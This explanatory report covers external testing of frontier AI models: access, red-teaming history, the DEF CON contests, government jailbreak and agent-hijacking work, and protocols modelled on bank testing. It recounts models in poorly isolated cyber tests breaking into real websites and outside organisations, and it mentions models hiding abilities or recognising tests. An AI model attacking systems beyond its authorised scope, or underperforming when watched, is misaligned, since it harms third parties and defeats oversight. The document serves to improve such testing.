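# External scrutiny of frontier AI models: test protocols, access and safe harbour

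## What external scrutiny and red teaming are

External scrutiny of artificial intelligence is the examination of an AI model, or the company behind it, by people the company does not employ. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the newest members of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. The developer is the company that trains a frontier model and controls access to it. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) uses "external scrutiny" for auditing, evaluation, red teaming and other research on large language models (LLMs) by government agencies, academics, nonprofits or private firms. The paper says this work should supply information about what a model can do, whether it reliably acts as its users and developer intend, and how it affects the world. Developers hold most of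 that information, and outsiders mostly get access to it on terms the developers set.

### Evaluation, red teaming and audit

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The tester typically gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses its responses, according to NPR's September 2026 report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, as an adversary would. An audit checks a developer's claims or practices against evidence or an agreed standard.

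The testing of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in 2026, illustrates all of them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model before release, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) gives a critical account of what followed. As an evaluator, AISI measured the model's hacking skill. It rated GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks and found that it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. As a red team, AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from using those skills. After six hours of expert work, it had a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round the safeguards generally.

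OpenAI then said that it had addressed the problem, and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. An auditor checking that claim would need the records of those campaigns and proof that the configuration they tested was the one released to the public. AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's statement. The measurement of hacking skill probably still held at launch, but the earlier red-team finding described safeguards that OpenAI had since changed.

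A review by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, comes closer to a real audit. METR examined a pilot risk report that Anthropic wrote about its own models in 2025. METR relied on existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Most of this evidence came from Anthropic, and such reliance on the company under review is normal for audits but is also their main weakness.

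Not all practitioners categorise external testing in the same way. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reserves "red teaming" for detailed attacks on particular safeguards and distinguishes it from "expert probing". In one expert probing exercise, specialists tested their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model, a version that answers any request, and scored how far its guidance would help a novice. OpenAI also describes methodology reviews. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it examined whether a malicious actor could retrain the model to be dangerously capable in biology or hacking. Few outside organisations have the infrastructure for that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and asked outsiders to criticise the methods and results. This is close to an audit, though OpenAI does not call it one.

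Because these words are used so loosely, a test's written terms matter more than its label. Those terms make up the protocol, and they cover scope, authorisation, access, conduct, reporting and publication. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes questions for testers to settle beforehand, including what they are testing, which threat they have in mind, which vulnerability they are looking for and what would count as success. These questions mostly concern scope, so a protocol needs separate terms on permission to attack the system and the right to discuss the results.

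### From war games to AI

In 1812 the Prussian army adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in "red teaming" to that game. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, the US military formally used the term as early as the 1960s, when a red team modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour against a blue team for the United States. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) adds a religious forerunner, the Devil's Advocate, whose job was to find flaws in a nominee's candidacy.

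Red teaming spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had teams attack classified systems as an outsider might and report weaknesses so they could be fixed. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. Security professionals came to distinguish red teaming from penetration testing, which looks for exploitable flaws in a system and typically takes between a day and a few weeks. A red team imitates a specific adversary with a specific goal, often for more than a month, and may test whether the defenders notice.

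*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed using such exercises in AI, starting with AI-assisted hacking and with attacks on machine-learning systems. Few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In July 2023, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) recorded voluntary commitments by companies to internal and external red teaming for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns. The commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any then released. They also did not specify who would do the auditing, as AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) pointed out.

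*Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024), written for the US standards agency NIST, distinguished at least four activities that the term "red teaming" covered by early 2024.

| Activity | Example | Nearest practice in computer security |
|---|---|---|
| In-house stress testing | Microsoft on GPT-4 and Bing: 20 specialists exploring freely, then more than 50 in weekly sprints | Boundary or stress testing |
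| Third-party stress testing | OpenAI before GPT-4: 50 hired experts, 10 to 40 hours of testing, about $100 an hour | Penetration testing |
| Crowdsourced contest | DEF CON hacker conference, 2023: about 2,200 people, 50 minutes, up to 21 tasks | Capture-the-flag events, bug bounties |
| Adversary simulation | RAND, a research organisation: 14 three-person cells planning a biological attack | Red teaming in the traditional sense |

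These differences affect what we can conclude from a result. A contest can find many flaws quickly, but 50 minutes of testing gives little evidence of what a patient attacker could do. RAND gave some of its cells an LLM and others only the internet, then had eight specialists judge the plans, to estimate how much the model added to an existing danger. Ee and colleagues recommend keeping this expensive design for catastrophic misuse.

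Security veterans have complained that the AI field adopted the term "red teaming" without much of the practice. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming and proposes adding AI expertise to existing cyber red teams, which already know how to test the ordinary software around a model. Majumdar and colleagues define red teaming more broadly, as a way of questioning a plan, starting with whether the problem needs AI at all. They argue that only hunting for flaws in a finished model misses most of the value of red teaming. The history of the practice supports their broader definition. But an assessor who receives a nearly finished model shortly before launch cannot question the plan behind it, so outside red teaming tends to focus on finding flaws in the model, even if the testers would prefer a broader role.

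### Assessors and independent researchers

Outside testers come in two kinds, with different needs. An assessor is an organisation that tests a model under an agreement with the developer or under legal authority. Its main difficulty is getting enough access to the model. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave assessors early versions of the model, some with fewer safeguards, and let several of them read its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Without such material, an assessor may fail to notice that a model is hiding its abilities during a test. In exchange, OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. Since autumn 2026, some assessors have begun embedded assessments, in which their staff work inside the developer. Critics of OpenAI's version find the access too narrow, according to Boise State Public Radio's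 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

An independent researcher has no agreement with the developer and usually works through the public product. The work consists of provoking behaviour that the developer wants to prevent, so the developer may suspend the researcher's account or threaten a lawsuit. The researcher first needs a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects good-faith testers. In the 2023 commitments, companies agreed to offer independent researchers incentives such as bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported.

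Some early work fell between the two. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's first tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots. The companies supplied some non-public access and computing credits, and METR wanted formal arrangements and access commitments for third-party evaluators. The post also quotes a caveat about the testing of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the organisation from which METR grew. It says that a reliable judgement would require experiments on the final deployed version, and that ARC would have to do its own fine-tuning (further training of the model). Three years later, AISI had the same difficulty testing the final version of GPT-5.5.

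### Why a developer's own tests are not enough

Developers test their models extensively, know them best and bear the primary responsibility for their safety. Anderljung and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on developers alone.

One concern is that a developer may misreport what it knows. The precedent cited is the tobacco industry, which concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years. On 5 November 2026, METR published an analysis of Anthropic's internal data that revealed a milder case. METR had read both the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration" in its AI development. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Boston 25 News) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and defended withholding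 details that could help others go faster. This does not resemble the tobacco fraud, but the public report alone would have given readers the wrong impression, and only someone with access to the private material could say so. Anthropic's redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe the discrepancy.

The other reason for external scrutiny is that a developer may not know everything its model can do. A general-purpose model has more possible uses and behaviours than any one team can explore, nobody fully understands its inner workings, and a company has some incentive not to look too hard for problems. Outsiders bring different expertise and motives. For example, OpenAI changed its safeguards after AISI's six-hour jailbreak. OpenAI lists protection against "self-confirmation" among its reasons for inviting outside assessors.

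Sceptics question how much any such test can establish. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. These objections apply equally to developers' in-house evaluations, so they are a poor argument for leaving testing to developers. They do strengthen the case for audits, because checking a company's records does not depend on the model behaving naturally when observed.

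### The ASPIRE framework

Bad scrutiny can be worse than none if it creates false confidence. Anderljung and colleagues cite Enron, whose external auditors failed to uncover ongoing fraud, partly because they lacked independence from its management. Their ASPIRE framework lists six requirements for effective scrutiny: access, searching attitude, proportionality, independence, resources and expertise.

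Scrutinisers need more access to a model than a chat window gives. They need to query it automatically and in bulk, fine-tune it, use versions without safety mitigations and compare it with its predecessors. They may also need access to its internals, information about its training data and outside data on its effects. Each added form of access raises the risk of a leak, so the framework combines access with security measures, such as controlled cloud interfaces that let scrutinisers use the model without receiving a copy of it.

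A searching attitude, as the paper uses the term, means that testers should try to "break" a model, drawing out undesirable behaviour, and "stretch" it, drawing out the most it can do. Fixed benchmarks go out of date and can be gamed, as emissions tests were when Volkswagen built cars that met the limits only during official testing. The paper recommends that scrutinisers think of themselves as scientists rather than auditors, because auditors compare a system with best practice, and little best practice existed in 2023. Testers also need legal protection for honest mistakes, or they will fall back on checklists instead of exploring.

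Proportionality means that riskier models get deeper scrutiny. The risk depends on how capable and how novel the model is, where people will use it and how many it will affect. Aviation regulators similarly examine a new aircraft more closely than a modified one. But nobody knows a model's capabilities before testing it, so regulators would have to predict them from earlier models and adjust as results come in.

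In this framework, independence requires the developer to give up some control over how scrutinisers are chosen and paid, the scope and methods of their work, their access, and what happens to the findings. Whoever controls access can in practice veto everything else. Developers may define independence more narrowly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists expertise and independence among the things evaluators need, but explains independence first in financial terms, saying that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. An evaluator could meet that condition even if the developer chose its questions.

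Resources are time, money and computing power. The paper notes that GPT-4 was evaluated for six months before release and recommends at least that long for later frontier models. In 2026 SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra. Expertise has to be broad across disciplines and cultures, and deep in a few fields, such as biological weapons, where only a handful of government bodies may have it.

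These requirements are in tension. People who know frontier models well have often worked with the companies that make them. Ee and colleagues, who recommended four of the six requirements to NIST, acknowledge that resources from a developer may compromise independence, and suggest public funding as one solution.

The framework remains useful, but the paper's account of the field is out of date. The British taskforce it describes, which had £100 million, has since become AISI, and the European AI Act, then a proposal, is now law.

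### Dates, 2023 to 2026

- 21 July 2023: seven US companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- November 2023: the ASPIRE paper.
- 19 November 2025: OpenAI publishes excerpts from its contracts with assessors.
- 12 September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slower pace of AI development.
- Mid-September 2026: Anthropic announces the first embedded evaluation partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture.
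- 29 September 2026: six companies sign a White House document pledging to work with an external auditor or evaluator.
- 15 October 2026: Anthropic announces employee-like access for a METR team.
- 16 November 2026: OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

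## What red-teaming organisations have learned

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports little consensus on suitable protocols for external evaluations, their scope, or how to disclose and act on the results. People who have run many red-team exercises are natural candidates to help write better terms for these evaluations. The case for involving them rests on three premises, each partly true: protocols tend to fail on practical details, red teams have already encountered those details, and what they learned on earlier systems applies to frontier models.

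### Protocols fail on details

Irregular, a security firm, tests the hacking skills of new models for several developers. It uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into an invented target. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Irregular had meant to isolate some of these exercises from the internet, but that a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one exercise, the invented target happened to share its name with a real domain, and the model exploited the real website, according to a passage of OpenAI's post quoted in Willison (2026). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Anthropic and Meta also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests.

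Two specific clauses in the protocol might have prevented this. One would require someone to check from inside the test environment, before every run, that it cannot reach the internet. The other would require invented targets to use names that nobody can register, such as names under the domain endings that internet standards reserve for testing. A promise of isolation in the protocol would not have prevented it, because everyone involved believed that the environment was isolated.

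Other failures have more to do with access than with know-how. External evaluators typically get limited access, technical information and time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes their access as dependent on the developer's discretion. Experienced testers can draft a clause on access, but they cannot make a developer sign it. AISI, for example, knew that it should test the final safeguards of GPT-5.5, but it needed OpenAI to make that possible.

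The same incidents raise doubts about whether experience prevents elementary mistakes, since Irregular made one even though leading developers trusted it with some of their most sensitive tests. OpenAI's post also covered a separate incident involving AISI. Irregular partly blamed "human oversight" in its post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. In the post-mortem, Irregular also called for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access during pre-deployment tests and promised a white paper on the subject.

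These lessons are useful, but learning them harmed other people. They suggest that internet access should stay off unless the protocol lists what the model may reach. They also suggest a duty to report incidents in full, which Irregular's own post would not have met. The Record pointed out that the post added nothing to earlier disclosures and did not give the total number of incidents.

### The DEF CON contests

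The largest early exercise was the Generative Red Team Challenge at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023. Each of the 2,244 contestants had 50 minutes with a randomly chosen model, according to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. The models came from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, contestants exchanged 164,208 messages with the models in 17,469 conversations. The contestants included 220 community college students.

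The contest produced 2,702 submissions, about 1.2 per person. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reported that judges accepted 76% of the submissions that claimed faulty maths, 61% of those claiming geographic misinformation and 45% of those claiming legal misinformation. Contestants found it much harder to make the chatbots break their own rules.

These percentages are shares of the attempts that contestants chose to submit, so they do not measure how often a model gets a sum wrong. A reporting clause should therefore require the total number of attempts as well as the number of successes.

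The time limit also affected what people looked for. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* found that crowdsourced testers with little time, at DEF CON and in an earlier exercise on Anthropic's Claude, concentrated on risks where an attack was likely to work quickly. Harder areas may have gone untested. A protocol can deal with this by setting aside time for each risk and requiring the report to list the areas nobody examined. The protocol should also say who writes the report. Staff from Google and Cohere, whose models were in the contest, co-wrote the DEF CON report.

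In 2024 the organisers changed the format so that contestants worked on a single model, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes a shift from finding one-off prompts to the process of reporting flaws. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 hackers took part in this open-ended bug bounty. A panel representing OLMo's safety programme ruled on each report and paid cash when a contestant showed that the model's public documentation needed correcting.

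A protocol could copy this design's use of a named body to rule on findings and a stated standard to judge them by. The drawback is that the vendor's representatives were judging the vendor's own model. For a frontier model, where more is at stake, the panel should probably include someone from outside the vendor.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft learned

OpenAI has hired outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company ran these campaigns up to late 2024. It first chose testers suited to the open questions about a model, then decided which version they would see, gave them an interface and instructions, and turned their findings into repeatable tests.

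Testing an early version without safeguards can reveal a model's capabilities while there is still time to act, but the results may be out of date by launch. Tests of the released product cover all its actual safeguards but come after the public has access. A protocol should therefore identify the exact version tested and specify which later changes would make the findings obsolete.

OpenAI asked red teamers to record each prompt with its output, the type of problem, a severity rating and the reasons for the rating. These records made the findings reusable. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many variations on the red teamers' prompts, then used the variations to check automatically whether the system refused or safely rewrote harmful requests. A clause on record-keeping should set this format at the start, since testers cannot easily reconstruct their reasoning afterwards.

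The paper also gives a good reason to leave some testing unscripted. Red teamers working on GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, a risk few people would have listed beforehand. A scope clause can reserve some hours for free exploration.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several risks of red-teaming. Testers have to think like adversaries and read harmful material, which can cause psychological harm. Their findings may help criminals. Testers also see new models before their competitors do, and many have research or business interests of their own. Agreements with testers therefore need clauses on informed consent, mental-health support, the handling of dangerous findings, and what testers may do with their early access.

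*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team carried out between 2021 and October 2024. The team starts with the harm a product could cause and works backwards to how an attacker could cause it. It describes each finding by the system tested, the person the tester imitated, the methods, the weakness and the impact. A test protocol could use those five headings as its report template, and several of the paper's cases translate directly into protocol clauses.

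| Microsoft's experience | Clause for a protocol |
|---|---|
| An outdated video component in an AI application could have given attackers access to internal resources | The scope includes the ordinary software around the model |
| A model usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when an image contained the instructions | Testers may use every kind of input the product accepts |
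| Testers generated 50 images per prompt to check for gender bias | Testers repeat each test a stated number of times and report the rate |
| AI graders proved less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons | Named specialists judge results in these fields |
| The team made the Phi-3 models safer through repeated rounds of attack and repair | Testers return after each repair |

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. Methods that calculate an attack from the model's internals need a lot of computing power and full access, and real attackers seldom use them. A small budget is therefore less of a handicap for an outside team, which should probably try simple attacks first.

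Outsiders can learn only so much from this record. Microsoft's red team is in-house, and its paper presents lessons and selected cases, with no overall failure rates that another team could compare with its own. The company's product teams are responsible for fixing what the red team finds. An outside assessor needs a contract to get the cooperation that an in-house team gets from its employer.

### Government testers at OpenAI and Anthropic

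OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both posted on 12 September, describe outside red teams that did get such cooperation. The teams were from AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two security flaws that it at first thought were useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, which makes an AI agent follow an attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker control the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within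 one business day.

If the rules had required CAISI to stop and report as soon as it found a flaw, it might have reported only two minor bugs. Rules of engagement should therefore let testers combine flaws, up to a stated limit. They should also set a deadline for the developer to respond.

AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from May 2025 until GPT-5 launched in August. OpenAI supplied prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal policy on biological misuse and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The teams met roughly once a week, and AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned configuration gaps that let harmful content through without triggering moderation.

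By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. A real attacker would probably have been banned along the way. When a developer disables bans so that testers can work faster, the reporting clause should therefore require the report to say how many flags each attack raised. Otherwise, readers will overestimate the danger.

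Anthropic gave the government teams models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so that they could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it. It also shared details of the safeguards' design and the scores that its classifiers, which screen conversations for misuse, gave each attempt. During critical phases, the teams were in touch with Anthropic every day. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign its safeguard architecture, because a patch would not have stopped related attacks. A test protocol should therefore schedule several rounds and name a technical contact with the authority to share safeguard details and classifier scores.

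These accounts come from the companies under test, which both had reason to present the work as a success. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that AISI had in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms CAISI's part in the work. Neither statement describes a particular finding, so outsiders cannot tell what the testers looked for and failed to find, or whether they disagreed with the companies.

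Still, the claim that longer testing finds more vulnerabilities is plausible. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, spent 40 hours on ChatGPT Agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, according to VentureBeat. This result is only loosely comparable with AISI's because the two teams had different targets and access.

The arrangement is also voluntary. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release in September 2026. AISI's findings therefore could not change the safeguards before launch.

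### Do the lessons carry over?

Rumman Chowdhury, who helped organise the 2023 DEF CON contest, has questioned how far experience from computer security applies to AI. She spoke at an October 2024 workshop organised by researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and her nonprofit, Humane Intelligence. According to the blog Freedom to Tinker, she thought AI could borrow some practices from security, such as legal protection for testers. But AI systems are probabilistic, and it is hard to say precisely what harm they do or what mechanism causes it, which makes the harm hard to fix.

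Bullwinkel and colleagues, from Microsoft's red team, write that when a prompt produces a harmful answer, testers may not know how likely it is to do so again, why it worked, or whether other people would call the answer harmful. By contrast, testers can usually reproduce and explain an ordinary security flaw and agree on its severity.

Statistics can deal with part of the objection. If a prompt causes a failure with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a failure rate of 1%, a team that runs the prompt 50 times has only about a 40% chance of seeing the failure. For a 95% chance, it needs 299 runs. Testers can therefore decide the lowest failure rate that matters and calculate how many runs the protocol needs.

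This calculation only covers prompts that somebody has tried, and an attacker can choose others. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, if a language model has any chance of producing a given output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. So a clean result cannot prove that a model is safe from attack. After a repair, testers also need to try variations of the attack, because a developer that does not know why it worked may have blocked only one version. Repeating a test cannot settle whether an answer is harmful, so the protocol has to define what counts as harmful before the test begins.

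Some security practice applies to AI almost unchanged. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent relied partly on traditional software flaws, and Microsoft's video component would have been a vulnerability in any application. AI researchers and developers could also adopt existing security rules for disclosing flaws. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the same workshop that he had started out as a penetration tester, in a field with rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when. In AI, he would write a paper and post it online. If a flaw also affected every company using the developer's model in its own products, it was unclear whom he should tell. A protocol can settle this by listing the recipients.

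The age of this experience may be a bigger problem than the randomness. In 2026 OpenAI observed that many earlier evaluations had treated models like chatbots, asking a question and judging the answer. Current models use tools and keep track of information over many steps. The 2023 DEF CON contest and most of the examples in OpenAI's 2024 paper belong to the earlier period.

The lessons from those exercises about instructions, records and testers' welfare should remain useful. Their lessons about time and containment are much weaker, because a 50-minute conversation reveals little about an agent that works for hours, and the chatbots tested at DEF CON posed no risk of breaking into outside websites. The government institutes' work and Irregular's mistakes are better guides to those parts of a protocol.

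### Security theatre

A more basic criticism is that red teaming may reassure people without protecting them. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* warns that offering it as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater". The paper examined six exercises from 2023 or earlier, including the DEF CON contest and OpenAI's tests of GPT-4. All six found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold a model. Only three resulted in published examples of harmful output. Details of the repairs were often missing, so outsiders could not judge whether the repairs had worked.

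If that is how red teaming works, a better protocol could make matters worse by making an empty exercise look more rigorous. The paper's own cases partly counter this concern, because in each one red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Releasing a model after repairs is also reasonable if the repairs work. The important question is whether any finding could have stopped the release. The paper suggests that internal teams may never recommend stopping a release because of conflicting interests, while external teams often lack the power to stop one.

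Before testing starts, a protocol can state which results would delay the release, who makes that decision and who checks the fixes. Ahmad and colleagues similarly write that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders. Red teams have the least experience with such thresholds, because developers have kept the release decision to themselves. They can say whether a threshold is measurable, but regulators, or others who answer to the public, are better placed to decide how much risk is acceptable.

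### Who should write which clauses

Testing firms have their own interests. CyberScoop reported that Irregular maintains models need internet access for a full test of their hacking skills. Irregular may well be right, but it also sells such tests. An established firm could likewise favour security requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford, and easily defend them as prudent. Its income may also depend on model developers.

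Leaving the drafting to developers instead would involve a conflict of interest at least as serious. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the "external" assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto negative results.

Dividing the work between red teams and outsiders seems better than leaving it all to either group. Red teams would draft the operational clauses on isolation, repetition, records and the welfare of testers, where their experience is strong and other experts can check their proposals. People with no stake in the testing business would have the final say on release thresholds, testers' qualifications and incident reporting. Publishing the drafts would also help, since practitioners have not settled these matters among themselves. A discussion summarised by the AI Security Institute left open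 what evaluators should prioritise, what information they should share and how flexible a report template should be.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, sets out the developers' collective view of three functions for outside assessors. They can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning. They can check its conclusions by other methods, including adversarial attacks. They can also supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks, particularly in specialised or classified fields. Most of what red teams have learned concerns adversarial attacks, so it is less help in deciding whether a developer's written argument for safety is sound.

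The Forum insists that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes and corporate governance. It points out that internal teams know their systems in depth, that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work, and that even expert attackers may miss the most dangerous methods, which sometimes emerge only after release. It adds that a document review shows how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they work in practice. These are sound reasons not to rely on outside assessment alone, but they do not make it optional. The report nonetheless recommends it only "where appropriate" and largely leaves the developer to judge when that is.

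The Forum advises giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, to protect trade secrets and model weights. Anthropic, a Forum member, reported a month later that extensive internal documentation had helped government testers concentrate on the most valuable targets instead of "searching blindly for weaknesses". The two positions are compatible only if "necessary" is interpreted broadly. A protocol that adopts the Forum's minimum should therefore let testers help decide what they need.

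## Rules of engagement for a test

The rules of engagement in a test protocol define what testers may do, to which systems, and when they must stop. In ordinary security work, they keep a simulated attack from becoming a real one. In September 2026, NPR reported that outside evaluators of AI models work without a uniform set of rules. That summer, models under test broke into the systems of real companies. Banks have had such rules for longer, and theirs are the best starting point for AI testing.

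### How Europe tests its banks

The European Central Bank hosts the centre that coordinates Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming, a method detailed in the bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). In these tests, skilled attackers, usually from an outside firm, attack a bank's live systems, imitating criminals or hostile states that might plausibly target it.

Authorities adopt TIBER-EU voluntarily, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes such "threat-led penetration testing" compulsory for the financial firms that authorities select. These firms must undergo it at least every three years, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. The European Commission's (2025) detailed standards under DORA mirror TIBER-EU's process and structure. According to a supervisory guide from the ECB (2025), only DORA and these standards are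 legally binding, and they take precedence over TIBER-EU.

Each test has five main roles. A small control team inside the bank manages the test and its risks. The blue team, which is everyone else defending the bank, does not know a test is under way. An outside threat intelligence firm studies who might attack the bank, and the red team carries out the attack. A test manager from the public authority checks that everyone follows the rules.

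The preparation phase begins when the authority notifies the bank and may last up to six months. The bank sets up its control team, assesses the risks, agrees the scope and hires the outside firms. In the testing phase, the intelligence firm proposes threats and the red team turns them into a plan. According to guidance from the ECB (2025), the plan describes the attacker being imitated, its motives, its targets and the expected routes of attack. It also lists possible "leg-ups", or help the control team can give if the red team gets stuck. Active testing then lasts at least twelve weeks.

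In the closure phase, the red and blue teams write reports, replay the attack together and hold a joint exercise called purple teaming. The bank then draws up a repair plan. If the test followed the rules, the test manager signs an attestation. Other European authorities can then rely on that test instead of ordering their own, which the framework calls mutual recognition. The test has no pass mark, but the test manager can refuse to sign if the bank cheats or the secrecy breaks down, in which case the test doesn't count in other countries.

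The rules on testers are strict because a clumsy attack on live systems could bring down a bank. The bank must check that outside firms have no conflicts of interest and meet minimum standards of skill and experience, and it must show the test manager the evidence. It may use its own employees as the red team only in exceptional cases and with the test manager's approval. An internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, all employed by the bank or its group's technology provider for the previous year. A bank that has used internal testers twice in a row must hire outside testers for the next test. DORA bars significant banks from using internal testers.

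### What the rules have to settle

The rules of engagement should define the threat first, because the other terms depend on it. An AI test may imitate a person misusing the model, or treat the model itself as the possible adversary. Irregular, for example, tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get unauthorised access to sensitive data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that several firms use threat models of this kind to design targeted evaluations, and recommends updating them regularly. A success rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows who the attacker was supposed to be and how much help they had.

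The rules must also define the test's scope. Under TIBER-EU, a bank lists its critical functions, usually no more than ten, and the systems that support them. For each system, it sets at least one flag, an objective that the red team tries to reach. The bank's management body should approve this scope document. An AI protocol needs two lists: what the assessor is testing, including the exact model version and safeguards, and what the model may access, such as machines, accounts and network addresses. The second list matters because an agent with tools can act on anything it can reach.

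The owner of the systems must authorise the test in writing. TIBER-EU contracts also list forbidden acts, including bribing or threatening employees and attacking systems outside the test's scope. If a bank rents part of its infrastructure, its contract with the supplier should allow testing there. By the same logic, a developer can authorise attacks on its own model and an assessor can authorise attacks on a network it has built, but neither can authorise attacks on a third party's website.

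Bank tests take place on live systems, so the bank first checks that it can restore them from backups. AI cyber tests usually use a cyber range, an artificial network with invented companies and planted weaknesses. The rules should specify who builds the range and which different party checks that it is isolated before each run.

Stop conditions need more automation in AI tests than in bank tests. A bank's control team can halt a test at any time if it fears damage to a system. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations or more within about 48 to 72 hours, so nobody can watch them all. The protocol therefore needs software that ends a run when the model goes outside the test's scope, and a named person who can end the whole test.

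That person should also be on the list of emergency contacts. In a bank test, the control team includes people at the top of the escalation chain for security incidents, so that they can stop the blue team from calling the police about a simulated attack. An AI test needs contacts at the assessor, the developer and any company hosting the range, all reachable whenever models are running. It also needs someone assigned to contact outsiders if the model harms them.

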